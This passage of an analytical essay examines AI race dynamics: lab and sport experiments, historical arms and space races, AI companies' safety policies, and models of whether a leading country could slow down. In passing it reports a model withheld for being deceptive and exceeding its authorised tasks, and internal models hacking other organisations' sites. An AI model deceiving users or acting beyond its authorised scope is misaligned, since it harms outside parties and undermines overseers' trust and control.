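| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No result for a gap | No result for a gap | Depends on the number of companies and their resources |

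## What experiments and past races show about leaders and followers

Race models differ on whether a follower gambles or gives up, and on whether a close rival makes a leader careless. Laboratory races with paid participants can test some of these predictions. Past races between states and the recent conduct of AI companies provide rougher evidence about races with higher stakes.

### A laboratory race between two companies

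*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by Fernández Domingos and Han describes the experiment closest to the AI race. The paper analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

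Unsafe development also earned a player 1.4 units more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did. But a player who chose Unsafe and then won or tied could lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a 90 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

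In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 units when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. But even at 90 percent, a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize and could expect 99 units. At the higher risks, both players could therefore gain from both choosing Safe, but each had a strong reason to get slightly ahead.

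Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance: that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their willingness to gamble in a separate lottery would predict their choices in the race.

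The group with a 10 percent maximum is harder to compare with the others. The researchers added it after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the others. After the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that people acted more safely when their own risk was higher.

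The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. In the fullest version of the main analysis, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.607. For a player who had just played Safe and would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, the rival's move raises that chance to about 65 percent.

The size of this effect depends on the method. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, the coefficient is lower, at 0.282, and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. But players can also make each other reckless, so the lower figure may leave out some real copying. The strongest predictor in this analysis is the player's own last move. People who had just chosen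 Unsafe were less likely to choose it in the next round than people who had just chosen Safe.

### Did falling behind make people less safe?

The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only if they had chosen Safe in the previous round. The table below is based on summed coefficients from the fullest analysis. Its last column shows how being one step further ahead changes the chance of choosing Unsafe for a player who starts at 50 percent.

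| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both players Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both players Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

Even the first result is fragile. Its p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. When the researchers left out each player's first choice of the race, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer significant (p = 0.113). They also turned to these questions only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely. In simpler models that estimate one effect of position for all players, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play (+0.065 or +0.106), but neither estimate was significant at the 0.05 level.

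However, being ahead could make players more cautious even if those averages don't show it. Unsafe moves are faster, so people who like to play Unsafe tend to end up in front. The experiment cannot fully separate this tendency from the effect of the lead, because players earned their positions through their own choices. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the two.

The rules also gave followers a reason to be reckless that real AI developers do not have. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe without any danger and earn an extra 1.4 units each round. A leader who chose Unsafe put the prize at risk. Followers may therefore have chosen Unsafe because it earned them more, not because they feared falling behind. An accident in a real AI laboratory could harm its developer and everyone else, whether or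 not that developer was winning.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which people imitate successful strategies. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was to start Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation matched the participants' behaviour best when success only weakly influenced which strategies people imitated, so it leaves much of that behaviour unexplained.

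### Head starts and effort

Economists have long studied leaders and followers in patent races, where players pay to develop an invention and the winner takes the prize. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 participants each played ten two-player races. Players needed 16 points of knowledge to win, and in each round they could buy none, one or two. Some races started level, and in others one player had a head start of two or four points. Every participant started ahead in some races and behind in others.

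In theory, a follower two points behind should give up at once, and the leader should then continue at the slower, cheaper speed. In practice, followers kept investing, but they bought an average of only 0.8 to 1.0 points per round, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and 1.7 for tied players. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time.

A narrow gap therefore made both sides work harder in this experiment. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in a different game, where tougher competition raised research spending by firms that were level and reduced it among those behind. In Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), however, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way theory predicted.

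In these games, faster progress costs money but harms nobody. An AI developer could respond to a close rival by renting more chips, which might not make it less safe, or by skipping tests, which would. The patent races support the claim that a smaller gap speeds up a race, but they do not show whether a developer would rent chips or skip tests.

### Close rivals and needless risks

Sport is a better test of risk-taking because speed can cause mistakes. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) studies professional biathlon, in which athletes alternate between skiing and shooting. An athlete who skis hard just before shooting gains time but misses more targets, and each miss brings a penalty.

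The researchers timed biathletes on the last stretch before the final shooting round. They skied faster when their nearest competitors were closer or when more competitors were nearby. The main results did not change when the researchers accounted for how much each athlete liked risk. This is some of the best evidence that a small gap leads to risk-taking, because the athletes knew their positions and had trained for years to make this choice. But a missed target hurts only the athlete who misses, so biathlon does not test whether people take the same chances with other people's safety.

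Gürtler and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which athletes and fund managers took more risks when they were behind. However, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017), in *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, looked for this behaviour in professional contests and did not find that trailing teams took the extra risks that theory predicts.

A leader may also need to take risks because its follower does. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead, and each side can take a gamble that adds or subtracts 20 points with equal probability. If only the follower gambles, the leader wins half the time. If both gamble independently, the leader wins three times out of four. If their gambles always succeed or fail together, the leader stays 10 points ahead and always wins. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) found that people's choices in a laboratory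 contest mostly followed this reasoning, and depended on the size of the lead and on how closely the two results were linked. American and Chinese developers train their models in similar ways, so a risky shortcut that works for one will often work for the other. A leader might therefore protect its position by taking the same shortcut as its follower.

People also take risks that do not help them win. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave 192 students 100 units each in every round and let them bet on a lottery with a 20 percent chance of success. Whoever had the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize. The best strategy was to bet nothing. In a group of four, a player who bet less than the other three would win whenever those three all lost their bets, which would happen 51 percent of the time.

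Students nevertheless bet an average of 18 units against one opponent and 37 against three. When they also learned how many units each round's winner had finished with, the average rose to about 50. The better the last winner had done, the more the others bet in the next round.

This resembles the copying in the AI race experiment, and it suggests that the kind of information competitors have about each other affects how much risk they take. News of a rival's success can encourage risk-taking, even when the success was luck. AI developers announce their best results but can keep their near-accidents private, so their competitors may overestimate the benefits of taking risks.

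### Role-played AI races

Role-playing exercises include the governments and companies that laboratory games leave out. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the United States, China and technology companies, all trying to develop radically transformative AI.

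Companies in the game generally ended up racing each other. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. When one side was about to win, the losing side often took military action to stop it from using its AI. A large lead at the end of a race therefore often provoked the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman fear.

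The findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who did not count how often each event occurred or vary the gap to see what changed. The game was also designed to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules set up something close to a race. The game can suggest ways a race might go wrong, but not how likely they are.

### The bomb, the missile gap and the race to the Moon

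Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one. But Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) shows that the German army concluded in early 1942 that nuclear weapons would not affect the outcome of the war. German research continued only on a small scale. The Americans did most of their work after that decision, while wrongly believing that Germany was a close rival.

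In November 1944, Allied investigators captured documents in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project the next month, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff never worked harder to speed up the work than in the months after Germany surrendered. By then, they had other reasons to hurry, above all the war with Japan. The perceived gap with Germany explains why the race began, but the work did not slow when that perception changed.

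In the late 1950s, Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Christopher Preble, 2004) describes how Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was ahead. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

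It is harder to show that the false alarm made the Americans less careful. By the mid-1950s, before Sputnik, the US Air Force had already adopted the practice of building missile bases before it had finished testing the missiles. Explosions later destroyed several Atlas silos.

The Soviet Union was the real follower, and it had a worse accident. In October 1960, a new missile exploded on its launch pad while crews were repairing it with the fuel tanks full. Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a history of the Soviet space programme, describes how the commander, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, had pressed the crews to launch quickly. The explosion killed Nedelin and scores of others.

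The Soviet space programme also took a serious risk after it fell behind. Between March 1965 and April 1967 it flew no cosmonauts, while the Americans completed ten crewed Gemini missions. It then launched Vladimir Komarov in the new Soyuz spacecraft, although all three uncrewed tests had gone badly. Komarov died when the parachute failed. Siddiqi describes political pressure to fly, which fits the idea that a follower takes big risks when it still hopes to catch up.

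The leader had a fatal accident too, when a fire killed three American astronauts during a ground test of Apollo 1, three months before Komarov's flight. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, left flammable material inside, and used a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. A leader can keep up a pace that it chose as a follower. The United States was ahead in crewed flight by then, but NASA was still working towards the 1969 deadline that Kennedy had set in 1961, when the country was behind.

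After the fire, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew no astronauts for about 20 months, but it still reached the Moon first. The Soviet Union also stopped crewed flights for about 18 months after Komarov's death. Both countries had strong reasons to stop, because another accident would have killed their own crews and set back their programmes. An AI developer would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it might be less willing to pause.

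Governments in these races often acted on an imagined gap or on a deadline from an earlier stage. If American officials today react to the lead they perceive, as Qian argues, then a larger real lead may do little to make them careful. The Soviet accidents suggest that a real gap can also cause haste. But a few famous cases cannot show how often this happens, because historians have written less about followers that carried on carefully.

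### How AI developers have reacted to their rivals

When DeepSeek's R1 model appeared to narrow the gap in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the competition and wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". That April, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to check OpenAI's latest models for dangers, whereas some had had months to test GPT-4. Some testers blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. The timing fits Anthropic's claim that a close race leads to less testing. But Google and other American companies were also close behind OpenAI, so DeepSeek may have had little to do with the shorter tests.

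OpenAI's revised safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing its rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar provision in 2025. Both policies allow a company to respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of its own, as many participants in the race experiment seemed to do.

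The reasoning behind these provisions is that one company's caution achieves little once a rival has created the same danger. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because if anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, a second model with the same ability adds less danger. It is much less convincing for accidents. Suppose a rival has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and a company's own shortcuts would create a separate 10 percent chance. The shortcuts would then raise the total risk by 8 points, from 20 to 28 percent, which is almost as much as the 10 points they would add if the rival were perfectly safe.

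In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to delay only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. The policy applies the breathing-room argument, that a lead gives a developer time for caution, to a single company.

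OpenAI was also near the front of the race during its most costly known act of restraint. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch AI's index until November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it.

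OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 while American rivals were only months behind, which is evidence that close competition does not always override safety. But it does not show that OpenAI would accept a long delay, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so much of the harm from releasing it would have fallen on OpenAI. A model that worked well for customers but created a small risk for everyone else would be a harder test of whether OpenAI would put safety first.

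These examples show little about how states would behave. A company can lose customers over a dangerous product and usually has to show its models to the public, while a government can run a military project in secret and may believe that its survival depends on winning. The US and Chinese governments might therefore take risks that OpenAI would not. They also have powers that no company has, such as forcing every developer in their country to slow down at once.

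## Whether the leader could slow down without being overtaken, and whether it would

If the United States made all its AI developers slow down at once, Chinese developers could keep going. How long the American lead would then last depends on chips, research and copying. Whether Americans would give up any of that lead for safety depends on what companies and officials want, so a country could have a year to spare and not use it.

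### How a follower closes the gap

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because the follower gains less from diffusion as the gap closes. On a scale where the leader starts at 0 and finishes at 100, the follower starts 5.8 points lower. In the first month, it gains about 0.14 points from its own research and 0.62 points from diffusion, which alone closes 10.6 percent of the gap.

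Diffusion's share of the follower's progress, 81 percent here, depends heavily on the assumed lag. In a simpler version with constant research speed, diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of that progress if the lag were four months and 58 percent if it were eight.

ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough check of how long Chinese labs would take to catch up if American labs stopped advancing. If Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to follow, they should need about that long to catch up on their own. They are actually only six or seven months behind, so they could catch up in that time if they kept up their recent pace. Twelve months is towards the upper end of this range of six to 14 months.

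A leader that slows down can stay ahead for much longer than one that stops. Suppose a leader is 30 points ahead and gains 5 points a month, while its follower gains 1 point a month from its own research plus 4/30 of the gap. If the leader slows to 3 points a month, the gap shrinks towards 15 points and stays there, because at that distance the follower also gains 3 points a month. But if the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about 8 months, instead of the 12 it would have needed from 30 points behind.

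To stay ahead indefinitely, the leader has to advance at least as fast as the follower would through its own research. Gan's follower does as much research as it could with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. A leader that normally puts half its compute into capability research could therefore cut that share to about 0.9 percent.

That floor is so low because Gan's follower is weak on its own. If the follower had a sixteenth of the leader's compute, used it equally well and put half of it into research, the leader would need to keep about 3 percent of its compute in research. If the leader had ten times the follower's compute, it would need to keep 5 percent.

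A follower that overtakes the leader might not stay ahead. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader waits 36 months and the follower passes it. After restarting, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because it has kept adding chips and the follower no longer has anyone to copy. The leader's recovery would matter little if China could use a temporary lead to do lasting damage.

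### Slowing down at the wrong time

How a country slows down matters as much as how long it slows down. Gan simulated several rules for the United States, with the follower still racing in each case. The table shows the chance that either side causes a catastrophe. All the figures assume very dangerous technology, so the differences between rows are more informative than the absolute levels.

| Rule for the leader | If the first to finish ends the danger from both | If the follower stays dangerous until it finishes |
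|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute goes to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers, research unchanged | 57% | 99% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

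A pause removes much more risk if the developer does safety research during it than if the developer only serves customers. In the first column, moving compute from customers to safety also cuts the risk from 80 to 57 percent without slowing capability research. A country with a large compute lead can therefore use some of its chips for safety research before it has to slow down.

The two rules at the bottom of the table raise the risk in the first column because they slow the leader mostly in the late stages. This finding conflicts with the advice of AI Futures Project, which prefers to slow developers then, partly because that is when models can help most with safety research. One of its proposals would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training.

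But Gan tests fixed rules, whereas AI Futures Project would let Washington relax its risk limit if China sped up. That would help only if American officials noticed the speedup in time. AI Futures Project also accepts that if companies cannot prevent theft and distillation, it may be better to spend more time at lower levels of AI ability.

If the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes, American restraint achieves much less, and making the follower safer would help most. With the 12-month pause, the total risk falls from 94 to 62 percent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47 percent if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A country that slows down alone would therefore have good reason to publish what it learns about safety.

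### Widening the lead before using it

Gan also simulated policies that hold the follower back. Halving the rate of diffusion lets the leader pause for 15.2 months instead of 12, and lowers the risk from 29 to 18 percent if the leader uses the extra time. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter allows a pause of 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24 percent. The first cut is larger, however, and a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months to the pause, so the results do not show that stopping distillation is the better policy.

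American companies and officials are already trying to prevent distillation and limit Chinese developers' access to rented chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models, but expects to need at least 12 if it loses all its overseas compute. These are anonymous accounts of company plans, but they suggest that a follower's pace can change within months.

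Distillation may recover, however. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers give Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign servers, and some resellers also sell their users' conversations as training data. OpenAI says its testers' success at extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions.

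Cutting off diffusion gives a leader a larger gap when it starts to slow down, but it also means the slowdown does less to slow the follower. The follower was learning less from the leader's new models, so it loses less when the leader stops producing them.

### Limiting compute or delaying releases

ChinaTalk's essay of December 3, 2026 examines two ways the United States might slow AI. The first is to restrict what developers use, such as compute or AI systems that automate research. The essay concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by doing this, but probably not all of it.

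Under the rule of 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute, American labs would lose about 3.25 months, or half their present lead, if they gave up half their compute. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, or nearly all of it. The real loss should be smaller, because Chinese labs would have less progress to copy.

The second way is to keep developing at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind public American models and nine months behind unreleased ones. If American labs held every new model back for another six months and Chinese progress slowed by the same amount, the lead of unreleased American models would grow to 15 months. If Chinese progress did not slow, that lead would stay at nine months, but the best American model on sale would be only one month ahead of its Chinese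 competitors.

ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it. American labs would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs would not necessarily gain that revenue. It also warns that nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like, and that estimates of how much China gains from distillation vary widely.

Delaying releases protects the public from misuse but does little about accidents inside a lab. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. AI Futures Project's rule about older models deals with such accidents better, because it probably lets the public use new models before their developers can use them for AI research.

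MTS Live's *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, the United States might be able to slow both countries without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. That amount may vary by company. Moonshot, for example, has said that its Kimi K3 model improved because of original changes to its architecture.

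A slowdown could be possible even if China were not wholly dependent. On these estimates, the United States could probably slow down for several months, and perhaps a year, before China caught up. American companies are also poorly protected against foreign spies, so if they race, China might steal the most dangerous models soon after they build them. AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while quickly improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead once AI surpasses human abilities.

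### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most AI safety laws proposed so far would hardly slow developers down. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander estimated the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal law. These measures focused on making the largest companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for abilities that could cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

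Alexander put the cost of such tests at about $25 million, which is at most 0.1 percent of the $25 billion to $75 billion he estimated for training a future frontier model. People at AI labs told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent. The next round of proposals, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1 percent.

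A 2 percent increase in costs would reduce a compute lead of 10 to 1 to about 9.8 to 1. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would shorten the lead by about three days. If Alexander's estimate were five times too low and the rules raised costs by 10 percent, they would shorten it by about two weeks. By contrast, selling China the advanced chips then under discussion could cut the lead to about 2 to 1, according to an IFP calculation that Alexander cites. Starting from 10 to 1, that would shorten the lead by more than seven months.

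Safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their models' weights, and better protection also stops foreign spies from stealing them. Tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. Alexander adds that modest rules could prevent an accident that would lead to a panicked and much more restrictive response.

The estimate covers the cost of paperwork and testing, so it is little help in judging deliberate slowdowns, such as Amodei's proposal that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors. Alexander accepts that much stricter rules could one day threaten the American lead, especially if China had solved its chip shortage by then. A government that rejects paperwork and testing rules because of China is therefore exaggerating their cost, but it could still have good reasons to worry about a long pause.

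### A country's lead and a company's lead

The United States has several leading AI companies, and each has only part of the country's compute. In an older forecast, AI Futures Project imagined that China would pool most of its chips in one project with 10 percent of the world's AI compute, while the leading American company had 15 to 20 percent. That company would have at most twice as much compute as the Chinese project, even though the United States as a whole would have a large lead. If the Chinese project put half its compute into research, the American company would need to put 25 to 33 percent of its own into research to match it, which would leave little room to slow down.

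Chinese companies still compete with each other and have not pooled their chips, so the leader's domestic rivals are the more immediate problem. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three equal companies that race for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. If one cuts its research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction when all three follow the same rule, which lowers it to 6 percent.

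A company in this model resists slowing down mainly because it could lose the prize. Acting together, the companies would accept a month's delay if it lowered their accumulated risk by 0.25 percentage points. A company deciding alone would require a reduction of 8.3 points, about 33 times as much. Gan chose the strength of competition so that the companies would race at full speed, so the result is not evidence that real companies are this reluctant. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the ratio falls from 33 to about 7.

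A national rule would solve the problem of domestic competition, but the foreign follower would still limit how strict the rule could be. The rule that brings the risk down to 6 percent leaves 0.06 percent of compute for capability research. Under that rule, a racing follower would overtake the leader after about 14 months in Gan's international model. The best constant share for capability research that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent, which leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe from either side if safety research stays at its usual 5 percent. Raising the safety share would lower the risk.

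### Why the lead might go unused

80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." An official who believes this will see a three-month slowdown as losing a third to a half of the lead. A larger lead might not change that official's mind, because Qian found that nobody in Washington could say how large it would have to be.

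American companies have made some safety commitments, but none forces them to slow down. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not mention the speed of development.

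Audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work. But when Gan raised every company's share of compute for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies also raced faster, because each advance had become less dangerous. The risk fell from 75 to about 54 percent. Under a common limit on speed, the same amount of safety research cut it to about 4 percent.

### Signs that companies would accept a slowdown

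Many people who build AI systems want the option to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. After the hacking incidents that month, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models, then largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. The pauses show that a serious incident can interrupt even a close race, but they are weaker evidence about whether a company would stop before anything went wrong.

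Both companies have also called for coordinated limits. Anthropic said the world would benefit from having a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing as soon as possible. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI.

One would expect this position from companies that fear losing ground to each other but would all prefer a slower race. It would also be an easy position to take for a company that expected no such rule to pass. Under OpenAI's argument, the decision would fall to a government whose officials have been reluctant to give up any of the lead.

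Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. This could spread practices like better testing or embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already accepted. It seems less likely to spread long delays, because a company that waits for months loses sales as well as a little prestige.

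### How to tell whether a lead is buying safety

If an American developer moved compute from capability research to safety research while its rivals were some way behind, that would be the clearest evidence that it was using its lead as Amodei recommends. An outside auditor could check the compute totals, but would have trouble deciding what counts as safety research, because much of that research also makes models more capable.

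AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from research that uses the compute they set aside for safety. A company would have little reason to use that compute for secret capability work, since its competitors could read the results. But it might also keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to protect them, which would make those experiments less useful. AI Futures Project would therefore start by requiring companies to set aside about 5 percent of their compute for safety, and raise the share to perhaps 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

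Evaluators with access to unreleased models could also record how long a company waits before using a new model internally, and why it stops waiting. A delay that ends because researchers have fixed a problem is good evidence of caution. If delays usually end when a competitor announces a new model, the lead does little to improve safety.

The size of the lead alone is poor evidence of whether the leader has slowed down. Slowing down should shrink the lead, but the lead can also shrink because the follower has improved. To distinguish the two, analysts would need to check whether American models were improving more slowly than the growth in American compute would predict and, if so, whether the compute not used to improve them had gone to safety work or to serving customers.

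The new limits on rented chips and the better defences against distillation may soon show whether the United States would use a larger lead to slow down. If the American lead grows by a few months in 2027, companies could test their models for longer without letting China get any closer than it is now. Congress could also pass a speed limit with less risk to the lead. If neither happens and officials ask for a still larger lead, the case for widening it to buy time for safety will look much weaker.

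## Whether a lead helps or hinders an agreement

A government that refuses to slow down alone might still agree to slow down if its rival does too. Anthropic expects Beijing to negotiate more readily when China is far behind. Sceptics reply that a country that is behind rarely signs an agreement that would keep it behind.

### What Washington could offer or threaten

The US government could offer to license better chips, let Chinese companies rent more of them abroad, or allow sales of chipmaking machines. It could also threaten to refuse licences, close the exemption for recommender systems, or stop foreign engineers from servicing machines that Chinese factories already own.

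Such a threat works only if Beijing believes Washington won't carry it out once Beijing agrees. That is hard to believe when the main purpose of the controls is to preserve the American lead. Amodei would keep the controls during the talks, which would deny China what it has asked for. According to NDTV, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said before the September 2026 summit that China would like Washington to remove export controls and other "containment measures" if it wanted cooperation on AI.

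Selling chips in return for a promise is risky because China could keep the chips and break the promise. Washington could sell in instalments, for example 100,000 chips after each successful inspection, so that it never risked more than one instalment. But each instalment would add to China's compute for years, and after the last one Washington would have nothing left to withhold.

Rented chips suit a bargain better than sold ones, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese tenant within months and inspectors can visit it. Beijing might not value the access very highly for the same reason. It does not seem eager for the H200 either. Bessent spoke in November of "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Newer chips or chipmaking machines would probably tempt Beijing more, but supplying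 them would also reduce the United States' lead more.

The US government's most valuable offer may be to slow down its own AI developers. A trailing country that expects to fall further behind gains a lot if the leader stops, even without getting any chips.

### Why a promise may not be enough

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why states go to war, which destroys things both sides want, when some settlement should leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot commit to not using its strength later.

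Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The first country has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, so it expects 50 from fighting and its rival expects 30. Both would do better with a split of 55 to 45. But if the first country's chance of winning will fall to 20 percent next year, it will then expect only 10 from fighting, and its rival could demand almost everything. The first country may prefer to fight now for 50 because it cannot rely on keeping the 55.

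Fearon also pointed out that states often bargain over sources of power, such as strategic territory. A state that concedes them will find the next demand harder to resist. AI chips are a clear example, because a country that receives them can build better AI and bargain from a stronger position.

By this reasoning, an expected change in the lead is more dangerous than a large lead. If both governments expected the United States to stay 12 months ahead, neither would have a special reason to act soon. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead keeps growing, which would give Beijing a reason to act while it still could. If Washington instead expected Chinese chipmakers to catch up in the 2030s, it would have a reason to use its advantage early. An agreement could remove both motives by keeping the lead from changing, if each side could tell whether the other was cheating.

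### A pause that both sides can check

Gan models this kind of agreement between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both promise to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research, and either can secretly break the promise.

A 12-month joint pause is only slightly safer than a pause by the leader alone, with a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 29. Its main advantage is that it can last longer without the follower overtaking. The chance of catastrophe falls to 7 percent with a 24-month joint pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month one. But if the follower remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, the chance is still 79 percent with a 24-month joint pause.

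To find out whether the two countries would keep such an agreement, Gan gives them these payoffs.

| Outcome | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It secretly advances and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

In the payoffs, survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of AI is worth 4, and the countries split the 4 equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

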